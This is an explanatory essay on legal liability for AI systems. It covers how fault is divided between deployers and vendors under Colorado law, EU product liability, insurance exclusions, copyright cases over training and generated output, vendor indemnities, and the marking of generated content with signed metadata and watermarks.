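*Mobley* leaves open how an employer and a vendor would divide any damages. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires courts to divide fault between deployers and developers according to their relative responsibility for the discrimination. The act creates no new joint liability, which would let a claimant collect the whole award from either company, but it preserves any that existing law allows.

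Suppose the Denver applicant wins $200,000. The court assigns 60% of the fault to the insurer, whose recruiters never read low-scoring applications, and 40% to the vendor, whose scoring scheme favoured recent graduates. The insurer owes $120,000 and the vendor $80,000.

Now suppose that the vendor sold the tool only for screening outside applicants, and the insurer used it to choose which of its staff to promote. An older employee wins $200,000. The act protects a developer if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. The vendor owes nothing under the act, so the insurer most likely owes the full $200,000. The insurer might argue that it should still pay only 60%, but that percentage came from different facts, and a court has little reason to reduce what a company owes when it repurposed the tool.

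| Situation | Insurer pays | Vendor pays | Claimant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use, both companies solvent | $120,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Intended use, vendor bankrupt, no joint liability | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Intended use, vendor bankrupt, joint liability under existing law | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Unintended use | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) call unintended uses "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved use. A vendor can lose the defence that a use was off-label fairly easily, because any one of the listed connections to the use is enough. A sales presentation about using the system for promotions could defeat the defence even if the contract forbids that use.

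The company that trained the underlying model probably won't be assigned a share of the fault, because it usually falls outside Colorado's definition of a developer. If its model caused the bias, the vendor may have to pay that company's share or try to recover the money by contract.

Colorado law voids any contract term that would make one company pay damages for another's discriminatory acts or omissions. The insurer therefore can't have the vendor pay its $120,000 share, and a powerful vendor can't push its $80,000 share onto a small employer. *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026) describes such terms as "completely voided", which is slightly too strong. The vendor can still enforce an indemnity against the deployer if the deployer used the tool off-label and the vendor had supplied the documentation that the act requires. In the promotion case, the insurer could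 then owe the vendor's legal fees on top of the $200,000.

The ban on indemnities is also limited to Colorado discrimination law. If the applicant won under the federal age statute instead, the act would not void the vendor's promise to reimburse the insurer, though a court might refuse to enforce that promise for other reasons.

### Whether a liability cap would survive

Software contracts usually cap what the vendor can owe its customer, often at the fees for the previous twelve months. Suppose the insurer pays the vendor $50,000 a year and the cap is that amount. The applicant never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't apply to her, and the vendor still owes her $80,000.

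The cap matters if existing law makes the insurer pay the whole $200,000 and the insurer then tries to recover the vendor's $80,000 share. The vendor would cite the cap and pay only $50,000, leaving the insurer to pay $30,000 for the vendor's fault. SB 26-189 voids any term that "has the effect of" holding a company harmless for its own discrimination, and the cap has that effect for the $30,000.

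The vendor would answer that the act otherwise preserves commercial terms, and that a cap limits what one party can claim from the other, whereas an indemnity covers claims by outsiders. The insurer's argument seems better for the $30,000, since the ban covers a term's effect as well as its wording. The cap should still apply to the insurer's other losses, such as the cost of replacing a tool it had to abandon. No court has ruled on this, because the act applies only to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

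### Product liability in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, would have had courts presume that a company's fault caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law in each of the 27 member states therefore still governs negligence claims over AI.

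The EU has replaced its general product liability law with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and that could include the company that trained the model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can also be liable.

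Claimants also get help with proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats reforms like these as recognition that opaque systems leave injured people short of evidence. The *Mobley* plaintiffs, for example, have neither ages nor test results.

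But the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A company therefore has no claim under the directive if its AI agent deletes its customer database or if it loses sales.

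Purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either. If the insurer ran its systems in Germany, the rejected applicant and the customer who went without flood cover would have to rely on German contract, negligence or discrimination law instead of the directive. The directive would be much more useful to the family of someone who died after a chatbot encouraged suicide, and the manufacturer could not use its terms of service to limit what it owed them.

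### What contracts and insurance cover in practice

Colorado voids indemnities for discrimination, so the insurer will want better warranties, which are contractual promises about the product. Vendors commonly warrant that software will perform as its documentation describes, but that is nearly useless against age bias if the documentation never mentions age. It would be more useful for the vendor to warrant that it has compared pass rates by age and will repeat the comparison before every material update. If the vendor broke that promise, the insurer could claim the cost of switching tools. Claiming its own $120,000 in damages would be riskier, because a court might treat that claim as a void indemnity.

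The insurer can also buy liability cover from another insurance company. SB 26-189 expressly allows this, so the other company can cover liability for discrimination that a vendor may not indemnify. An employment practices policy normally covers claims by job applicants, and a professional liability policy may cover a chatbot's bad advice. General liability policies cover some advertising injuries, which can include copyright claims.

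Carriers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broad version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, while a narrower version removes cover only for advertising injury. The insurer's marketing team could lose cover under either version. W. R. Berkley, a commercial carrier, has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

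Other carriers see a market, and Tran reports that major insurers are piloting cover for financial losses from chatbot errors, where it is relatively easy to identify the victims and add up their losses. Deployers still have to read every policy renewal. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says insurers, courts and regulators are "sending businesses the bill" for answers that chatbots invent.

An employer can easily end up with a capped claim against its vendor, no indemnity and an insurance policy that excludes AI claims. For a company with 2,000 staff, a single $120,000 share of liability is a minor expense, but 500 such shares from the same flaw would cost it $60 million.

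### Attempts to hold developers liable

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

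These suits could make developers much more careful, but OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of the product at issue, as Google was in Munich. A victory for the states would not settle who is liable for harm caused by a chatbot that the insurer built on a rented model.

A bipartisan group of senators wants to go further. On September 30 they called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents. Because the proposal includes users, a company that deployed an agent could be liable along with the agent's developer if the agent attacked someone else's network. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley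 introduced in September 2025, deals more directly with everyday harm. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and place liability mainly on developers. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Congress has not enacted either proposal.

California has chosen to build up auditing instead. On September 9 Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate expert organisations to evaluate AI systems, and it has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating them. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess.

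When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, the bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against suits for personal injury and property damage. Accounts of the enacted law describe how the state will choose and supervise evaluators but mention no protection in court for developers that pass an evaluation. A developer could still offer a good audit as evidence of reasonable care, but a court should be cautious about it. Sellers cites Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in the aggregate while systematically screening out particular groups.

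### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

People who want developers to pay usually point first to the developer's control over the system. A developer can fix a flaw once for every customer, whereas ten thousand deployers would each have to discover it and work around it. The developer can also spread the cost of injuries through its prices. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that the companies that make chatbots need to be accountable for the harm their chatbots do. This is convincing for a consumer chatbot that encourages self-harm, because the behaviour comes from the developer's own model and product, and no other company can stop it.

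This argument is less convincing for the hiring tool. The model's developer sees little of how employers use the scores. If it had to pay for every bad use, it would probably prohibit using the model for hiring in its terms of service, or charge all its customers for the risk, including those with low-risk uses such as writing greeting cards. A developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw them if employers misuse the model.

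Deployers choose what to use AI for and can see the results, and the injured person knows who the deployer is. In an essay that Heaton discusses, security writer Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that would be liable for a human writer's mistake should still be liable if it replaces the writer with software. This rule would be simple for victims and would give deployers a reason to prefer suppliers that test their products.

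That last benefit depends on deployers recovering losses from their suppliers. If a vendor's contract caps its liability at $50,000, a deployer's $10 million loss puts little direct pressure on the vendor, though the vendor may lose the customer. A deployer also can't investigate a failure in a model it can't inspect. Tran considers a company that builds a medical chatbot on a foreign developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, Tran finds the company's liability relatively clear but the developer's unsettled. Without some claim against its suppliers, a deployer may have to pay for defects in a model it knows less about than they do.

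Tran also cites nuclear power, where international conventions make a plant's operator liable regardless of fault and require it to carry insurance. Victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier made the mistake. This supports making the deployer pay first, but the comparison is limited because a nuclear operator can inspect its reactor far more closely than an employer can inspect a rented model.

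For decisions about people, the best arrangement is probably to make the deployer pay the victim in full and let it recover the vendor's share, with no contractual cap on that recovery. The applicant would have one company to pursue, and the two businesses, which chose each other, would bear the risk that one of them goes bankrupt. Colorado's division of fault gives vendors a reason to improve their tools, but unless existing law imposes joint liability, the applicant bears that risk and loses $80,000 if the vendor goes bankrupt before paying.

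## Copyright in training data and generated output

Copyright gives the creator of a text, picture or song the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. Claims over a chatbot's bad advice usually depend on whether somebody was careless, but a company that publishes an infringing copy is liable even if nobody there knew it was infringing. The insurer's marketing team could therefore infringe copyright by publishing a picture it believed to be new.

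An advertisement made with a generator raises three questions, and the answer to one rarely settles another.

| Question | Who is exposed | The insurer's advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Was it lawful to train the generator on protected works? | The developer | The insurer took no part in the training, but could lose the tool or have to pay more for it |
| Does this advertisement infringe? | The insurer, and possibly the developer | The insurer published it, so it is the obvious defendant |
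| Does anyone own the advertisement? | Nobody faces a claim, but the insurer bears the loss | A competitor may be free to reuse the picture |

Whether training a model infringed copyright is a separate question from whether its output does, though news coverage often confuses the two. A ruling that training was lawful doesn't help an insurer whose advertisement reproduces somebody's drawing. And a generator trained on stolen books can still produce a leaflet that doesn't infringe any copyright.

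### Whether the training was lawful

In the United States, developers rely mainly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work rather than merely replacing it.

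Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books and scanning print books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that downloading millions of books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library was not. The downloads led to the $1.5 billion settlement, which another judge approved on July 20, 2026. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, 91% of which authors or publishers have claimed.

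The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Federal law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For 482,000 books, the total could range from about $360 million to $72 billion, so both sides had good reasons to settle. The settlement releases only past claims and doesn't cover what Claude writes.

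In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but seemed much more reluctant than Alsup. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence would often win, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the books it was trained on, which lawyers call market dilution. This is the point most likely to decide future cases, and the two judges disagree on it. Alsup had dismissed much the same argument by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates more competition for authors.

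Illustrators might have the best evidence of dilution. When the insurer generates a picture for an advertisement, it may well be doing so instead of paying an illustrator, whereas few people read a chatbot's output in place of a particular novel.

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training went against the company that did the training. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several graded passages from court opinions. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write above each opinion. In the trial court, Judge Bibas (2025) revised his earlier opinion in the case and rejected Ross's fair use defense. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware,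 agreed on September 29, 2026.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross's system, which only returned passages from existing opinions, wasn't generative. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. Ross's users never saw a headnote, but the court considered the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Ross and Westlaw both used headnotes to help researchers find law. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court responded that "ease is not a justification for copying". The court also gave little weight to the fact that Ross had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's headnotes.

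Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) counters that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three differences between Ross's case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's AI generated nothing, the summaries Ross copied were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with its source. Those differences are large, but the court looked past the training to the product it served, and that method could hurt a developer whose chatbot answers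 questions that people used to take to a newspaper.

That is roughly what *The New York Times* alleges in the suit it filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The Times and other publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If a court awarded the $750 minimum per work, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial. The publishers argue that a chatbot delivers news to readers just as their articles do, that OpenAI copied the articles whole, and that OpenAI's own experts admit its models could have learned to generalise without those articles (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). OpenAI answers that it analyses articles to build something different, and the federal government has sided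 with OpenAI.

The publishers also say that OpenAI removed authors' names and copyright notices, which section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act can forbid. Mullin (2026) reports in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected a broad reading of that section in September, making claims under it harder in the western states. The New York judge doesn't have to follow that ruling.

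European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency dropped its claim about training during the London trial because it couldn't show that any training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the weights did not store Getty's photographs. A week later the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs, and the court held that a memorised work is a copy inside the model. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has reserved the right,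 but the court held that this exception didn't cover memorised lyrics.

Some of the disagreement comes from the facts, since GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics. A company that rents access to a model can mostly ignore the dispute, but a company that downloads the weights to its own servers in Germany cannot, because the download may also copy whatever the model has memorised.

| Case | Status | For a company that only uses a model |
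|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Settlement approved, July 2026 | No protection against claims over output |
| *Kadrey* | Training ruling stands; claims over sharing pirated books by BitTorrent continue; authors have sought leave to appeal | No protection against claims over output |
| *Ross* | Affirmed on appeal, September 2026; Ross wants the full court to rehear it | A warning against training its own tool on a supplier's content to replace that supplier |
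| *New York Times* | Awaiting a ruling | Possible changes in price or availability, and in what chatbots may quote |
| *Getty* | Stability won on copyright; Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 | Weights that store no pictures are not infringing copies in Britain |
| *GEMA* | GEMA won in the trial court, subject to appeal | Hosting weights in Germany may involve copying |

In its request for a rehearing, Ross complains that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that Meta, in response to the remaining *Kadrey* claims, argues that uploading books to other BitTorrent users was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use.

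None of these plaintiffs sued a customer for a developer's training. But the insurer would be doing its own training if its marketing team uploaded an illustrator's portfolio to teach the generator a house style. The insurer would then be the one copying, and it would need a fair use defence or a licence.

### Whether an advertisement infringes

Suppose the marketing team asks the generator for a watercolour of a lighthouse in a storm, with a small house beside it, and publishes the result. An illustrator in Maine recognises her own drawing in the image, including the house's crooked chimney.

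The illustrator must prove that her drawing was copied and that the advertisement is substantially similar to it. Copyright doesn't cover lighthouses, storms or a watercolour style, so the case depends on details such as the chimney and the composition. If the insurer's own designer had painted the picture without ever seeing hers, the insurer would have a complete defence. A designer who uses a generator may never have seen the drawing, but the model may have been trained on it, and it would be strange if using software let a company avoid liability. The illustrator therefore needs to know whether her drawing was in the training data. If she can't find out, she has to argue that the two pictures are too similar to be a coincidence.

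If the illustrator registered the drawing in time, she can ask for up to $30,000 in damages without proving any loss. A court can award as little as $200 if the insurer had no reason to suspect infringement. Fair use would be a weak defence, since illustrators license drawings for use in advertisements.

It is less clear whether she can also sue the developer. American courts have not clearly settled who makes the copy when a customer's prompt and a developer's model produce it together. If the customer does, she could accuse the developer of contributing to the infringement, but that became harder in 2026, when the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability for internet providers (Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026)). The Munich court, by contrast, held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that appeared in answers to simple prompts, because OpenAI had chosen the training data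 and built the model. A more elaborate prompt, such as a detailed description of the illustrator's drawing, could shift responsibility to the user.

How often this happens is disputed. In the Times case, OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 833,000, a rate at which a team that generated 5,000 texts would have roughly a 0.6% chance of getting even one. But the figure comes from a defendant's expert and counts only word-for-word text in ordinary chats, not close paraphrases. It is also a poor guide to pictures, which can infringe without matching exactly.

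The risk also depends on whether the tool searches the web. Many chatbots now fetch pages and use them to write an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has told the New York court that OpenAI's training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably wasn't. This distinction seems right, because the model has the fetched article's text as input when it writes, and the answer may well replace a visit to the page. For an article on storm-proofing a roof, the marketing team would be safer turning web search off, or at least comparing the draft with the pages the tool cites.

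A company that hired an advertising agency would still bear the risk. In that case, Ross's contractors did the copying, and Ross did not contest on appeal that it was responsible for their actions.

Generated images can also infringe trademarks. Getty won a small part of its London case because early versions of Stability's model had produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. A generated advertisement with another company's half-formed logo in the background could lead to a similar claim, even if it didn't infringe copyright.

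### Who owns the advertisement

The insurer may also be unable to stop a competitor from using the lighthouse. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a US copyright for a picture, listing a machine as its sole author. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

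*Thaler* doesn't settle the usual situation, in which a person uses a generator as a tool. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result for that person to be its author. A person can still own what they add, such as their own drawing, their changes to the generated picture, or a creative arrangement of several elements. The office had already taken this approach in 2023 with a comic book that contained generated pictures, registering the text and the arrangement of words and images but not the individual images.

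If the marketing team writes two paragraphs of copy, generates the lighthouse image with AI and lays out the page, the insurer probably owns the paragraphs and perhaps the layout. A competitor could copy the lighthouse into its own advertisement. The slogan is probably free to copy as well, because copyright doesn't cover short phrases, though trademark law may protect it. This hardly matters for most advertisements, because they run for six weeks and have little value afterwards. It matters a lot for a mascot or anything else the insurer plans to use for years, and the safest course in those cases is to have a person draw it.

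Vendors commonly state in their terms that the customer owns the output. This settles ownership between the vendor and the customer, but if the output isn't protected by copyright, the vendor has no copyright to transfer.

### What the disclosure rules reveal

The illustrator and the insurer both want to know whether her drawing was in the training data, and the insurer would prefer to know before it publishes. Unlike SB 53, California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires some disclosure about training data. A developer of a generative AI system offered to the public must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. AB 2013 sets no penalty of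 its own. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces developers to disclose trade secrets, and a federal judge declined to suspend it in March 2026.

The law may also apply to the insurer. It defines a developer to include anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for public use, and the insurer's own programmers built the customer chatbot. If they tested or fine-tuned it on old customer emails, the insurer may have to post a summary of those emails.

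The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect copyright owners' reservations of rights against data mining. Providers must also publish a summary of training content on a template from the European Commission. Both duties apply to free and open-source models too, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that sign the more detailed copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise not to bypass paywalls or crawl known piracy sites, to obey websites' machine-readable instructions to crawlers, to take measures against infringing output, and to accept complaints from rights holders.

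The May 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is an example of a real disclosure that falls far short of the information needed for a rights check. Claude generates text but not pictures, so the check would cover the wording of an advertisement.

| What a rights check needs | Anthropic's system card | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Was this particular work used? | No answer | No answer |
| Which websites did it come from? | "Publicly available information on the Internet" | The largest tenth of scraped domains, by amount of content |
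| Did the owner agree? | Some data came from third parties, contractors and users who opted in | Whether the provider has licences, but not with whom |
| Did the developer get it lawfully? | Its crawler follows sites' instructions and avoids pages that need a password | How its crawlers behave and how it respects reserved rights |

The EU template is better because an owner can at least look for a domain. It would help a newspaper more than the illustrator, whose own website is unlikely to be in the largest tenth of domains. If the drawing came from a big picture-sharing site, the summary would list that site but not her.

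Even a court order may not produce a reliable list. In a case about magazines, Meta disclosed only nine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge told its lawyers that this "seems rather fanciful to me" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). Developers have a partial excuse, since a scraped dataset can hold billions of files without any record of who owns them. If a law required a full list of works, many developers wouldn't have one.

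A deployer can still use these documents to choose between suppliers. Adobe, for instance, says it trained the first version of its Firefly image generator on licensed stock pictures and works whose copyright had expired, which makes an accidental copy of the Maine drawing much less likely. This does not rule out a copy, because some of the stock pictures turned out to have come from other companies' generators.

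### What vendors' indemnities cover

The insurer can't check the training data, so it has to rely on its vendor's promise to pay if there is a copyright claim. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all offer business customers this kind of indemnity. The terms below are the ones they published in 2025. Vendors revise their terms often, and the version in the insurer's contract is the one that applies.

| Clause | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google |
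|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A claim over the customer's use or distribution of output from a covered product | A claim over the use or distribution of output, or over training data | A claim over unmodified output, or over training data |
| Safety features | Void if the customer disables or evades filters; on configurable services, the customer must also put required safeguards in place | Void if the customer disables, ignores or doesn't use relevant filters or citations | Void if the customer disregards, disables or gets around filters, citations or instructions |
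| Edited output | Void if the customer knew or should have known that the edit would probably infringe | Void if anyone modified the output or combined it with another company's product | Not covered |
| Knowing infringement | Void if the customer knew or should have known | Void if the customer knew or should have known | The same, and also void for use after a rights holder complains |

All three companies also exclude trademark claims over the use of output in business and require the customer to have the rights to its inputs. If a designer uploads a photograph from a rival's brochure and asks for something similar, none of the three will cover a resulting claim against the insurer.

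The marketing team is most likely to lose cover through the clause on editing. Hardly anyone publishes a generated picture untouched. The designer crops the lighthouse, warms the colours, and adds the insurer's logo and a stock photograph. On a literal reading, those edits end both Google's and OpenAI's cover for the output. A court might say that cropping shouldn't matter because it has nothing to do with the crooked chimney, but the insurer would be arguing this against a vendor with good lawyers. Microsoft's wording is safer because an innocent edit leaves the cover in place.

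The Copyright Office protects what a person adds to a generated picture, but two of the three vendors withdraw cover for output that somebody has changed. As the designer puts more work into the lighthouse, the insurer owns more of it, but the vendor becomes less likely to pay for a claim. The designer can help a little by keeping the original output and a record of every change, which would show whether the similarity behind a claim came from the generator or the edit.

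The words "should have known" also matter. If the prompt had asked for a lighthouse in the style of the illustrator, by name, the request would have been lawful, because copyright doesn't protect style. But the prompt would be the first evidence the vendor would cite if it wanted to refuse cover. Marketing staff should leave living artists' names out of prompts for this reason alone.

Now suppose the indemnity does apply. The vendor pays the illustrator's $30,000 award and $25,000 in legal fees, a total of $55,000. But the insurer has to withdraw the advertisement and loses $80,000 in advertising space it had already booked. The vendor doesn't pay for this, because the indemnity doesn't cover the customer's own losses. The insurer must report the claim promptly and let the vendor run the defence, so the vendor may settle when the insurer would rather fight. The insurer also has to check that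 its plan includes the indemnity. OpenAI announced its promise in 2023 for the enterprise version of ChatGPT and for developers who pay to use its models, so an ordinary business subscription may not be covered. The lawyer should find out whether the contract's general liability cap limits the indemnity.

These promises are still worth having. A large customer can ask for better ones, starting with cover for the ordinary edits that advertising requires.

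### Whether legislation is needed

Rights holders and developers both tend to say that the law already favours them, so neither is pressing hard to change its core. OpenAI accuses the Times of discarding half a century of fair use for "an undeserved payday", in a post that Rijo describes. The publishers answer that copyright has never been an "opt out" system in which silence counts as consent. The federal government told the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office was more sympathetic to rights holders on the law and accepted the market dilution theory. But it advised against legislating yet because a licensing market was developing.

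When developers and rights holders want legislation, they want different things. Developers want certainty that they may train on public material, and OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for something similar in March 2025. Rights holders want developers to disclose what they train on and ask permission first. Congress has several bills on the subject.

The case for waiting is that courts can distinguish situations that a statute might treat alike, such as bought and pirated books in *Bartz*, or training and retrieval in the Wikimedia brief. A statute may also settle less than people hope. The EU adopted its data mining exception in 2019, and six years later the judges in Munich still had to decide whether it covered memorised song lyrics. But the Times case has gone almost three years without a ruling on fair use, and appeals could easily take two more.

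Disclosure is the better candidate for legislation now. Fair use is a defence, so a court considers it only after an owner has shown that copying took place, and the illustrator in Maine has no way to show that. Developers' worry about trade secrets is a fair objection to publishing a full inventory of training data, but a much weaker one to a search service that lets owners check whether a particular file or web address was included. Such a service would reveal little about how the developer mixed and filtered the data. It would also be useful to the insurer, provided that deployers could search it before they publish.

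Almost nobody in this debate represents companies that deploy AI. Suppose an insurer publishes a generated picture of a lighthouse that infringes an illustrator's copyright. A law that settled whether training is legal, either way, would not change the insurer's liability. Congress could limit what a company owes if it used the generator normally and withdrew the picture as soon as the copyright owner complained, much as it already protects websites that promptly remove their users' infringing uploads. The illustrator would then need a clear right to recover the rest from the developer, or she would bear that loss herself.

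## Marking and tracing generated content

If the designer crops the lighthouse picture and warms its colours, the insurer may lose its indemnity, and the edits can also erase the evidence that AI made the picture. Several laws now require companies to record this evidence of origin, known as provenance, but most of them apply to the developer that makes the generator or the platform that shows the result, and few apply to anyone in between.

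### Four ways to identify generated content

| Technique | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Words, an icon or a spoken notice tell the audience that AI made the content | Cropping or cutting |
| Signed metadata | A record of origin travels with the file, protected by a digital signature | A screenshot, or software that drops the record when saving |
| Invisible watermark | A hidden pattern runs through the pixels, the sound or the choice of words | Paraphrasing, heavy editing, or redrawing the picture with another model |
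| After-the-fact detection | Software estimates from the content alone whether AI made it | New models, unusual human writing and plain error |

After-the-fact detection needs no cooperation from whoever made the content, but its mistakes can harm people. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, it would have caught 26 of them and wrongly flagged 81 of the other 900. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Newer detectors are much better, but a wrongly accused writer still has no mark to examine or dispute.

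### How a signed record works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. When a generator finishes a picture, its software writes a manifest, a short record of which tool made the picture and when. The software adds to the manifest a hash of the picture, a string of characters that comes out differently if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer holds.

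To check the record, another program recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. It uses the developer's public key to confirm the signature and checks that a recognised authority has certified that key. If the designer edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second signed manifest that describes the change and refers to the first. Other software may remove the record, or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches the picture.

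According to TechInformed, a technology news site, C2PA makes provenance "tamper-evident" but doesn't stop anyone from removing it. A screenshot, for example, is a new file with no manifest, and it looks exactly like a picture that never had one.

A valid signature shows only who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing cameras after a photographer used the multiple-exposure feature to get a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't really captured.

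### How a statistical watermark works

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when the content is copied to another file. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) described a simple version for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to generate a random split of the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more than half the time.

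Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens. In ordinary writing about half will be green. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

and a large value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the watermark makes 70% of tokens green.

| Text | Tokens | Green | Chance of at least this many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
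| Two paragraphs straight from the model | 200 | 140 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| The same text after a copywriter replaces half the words | 200 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
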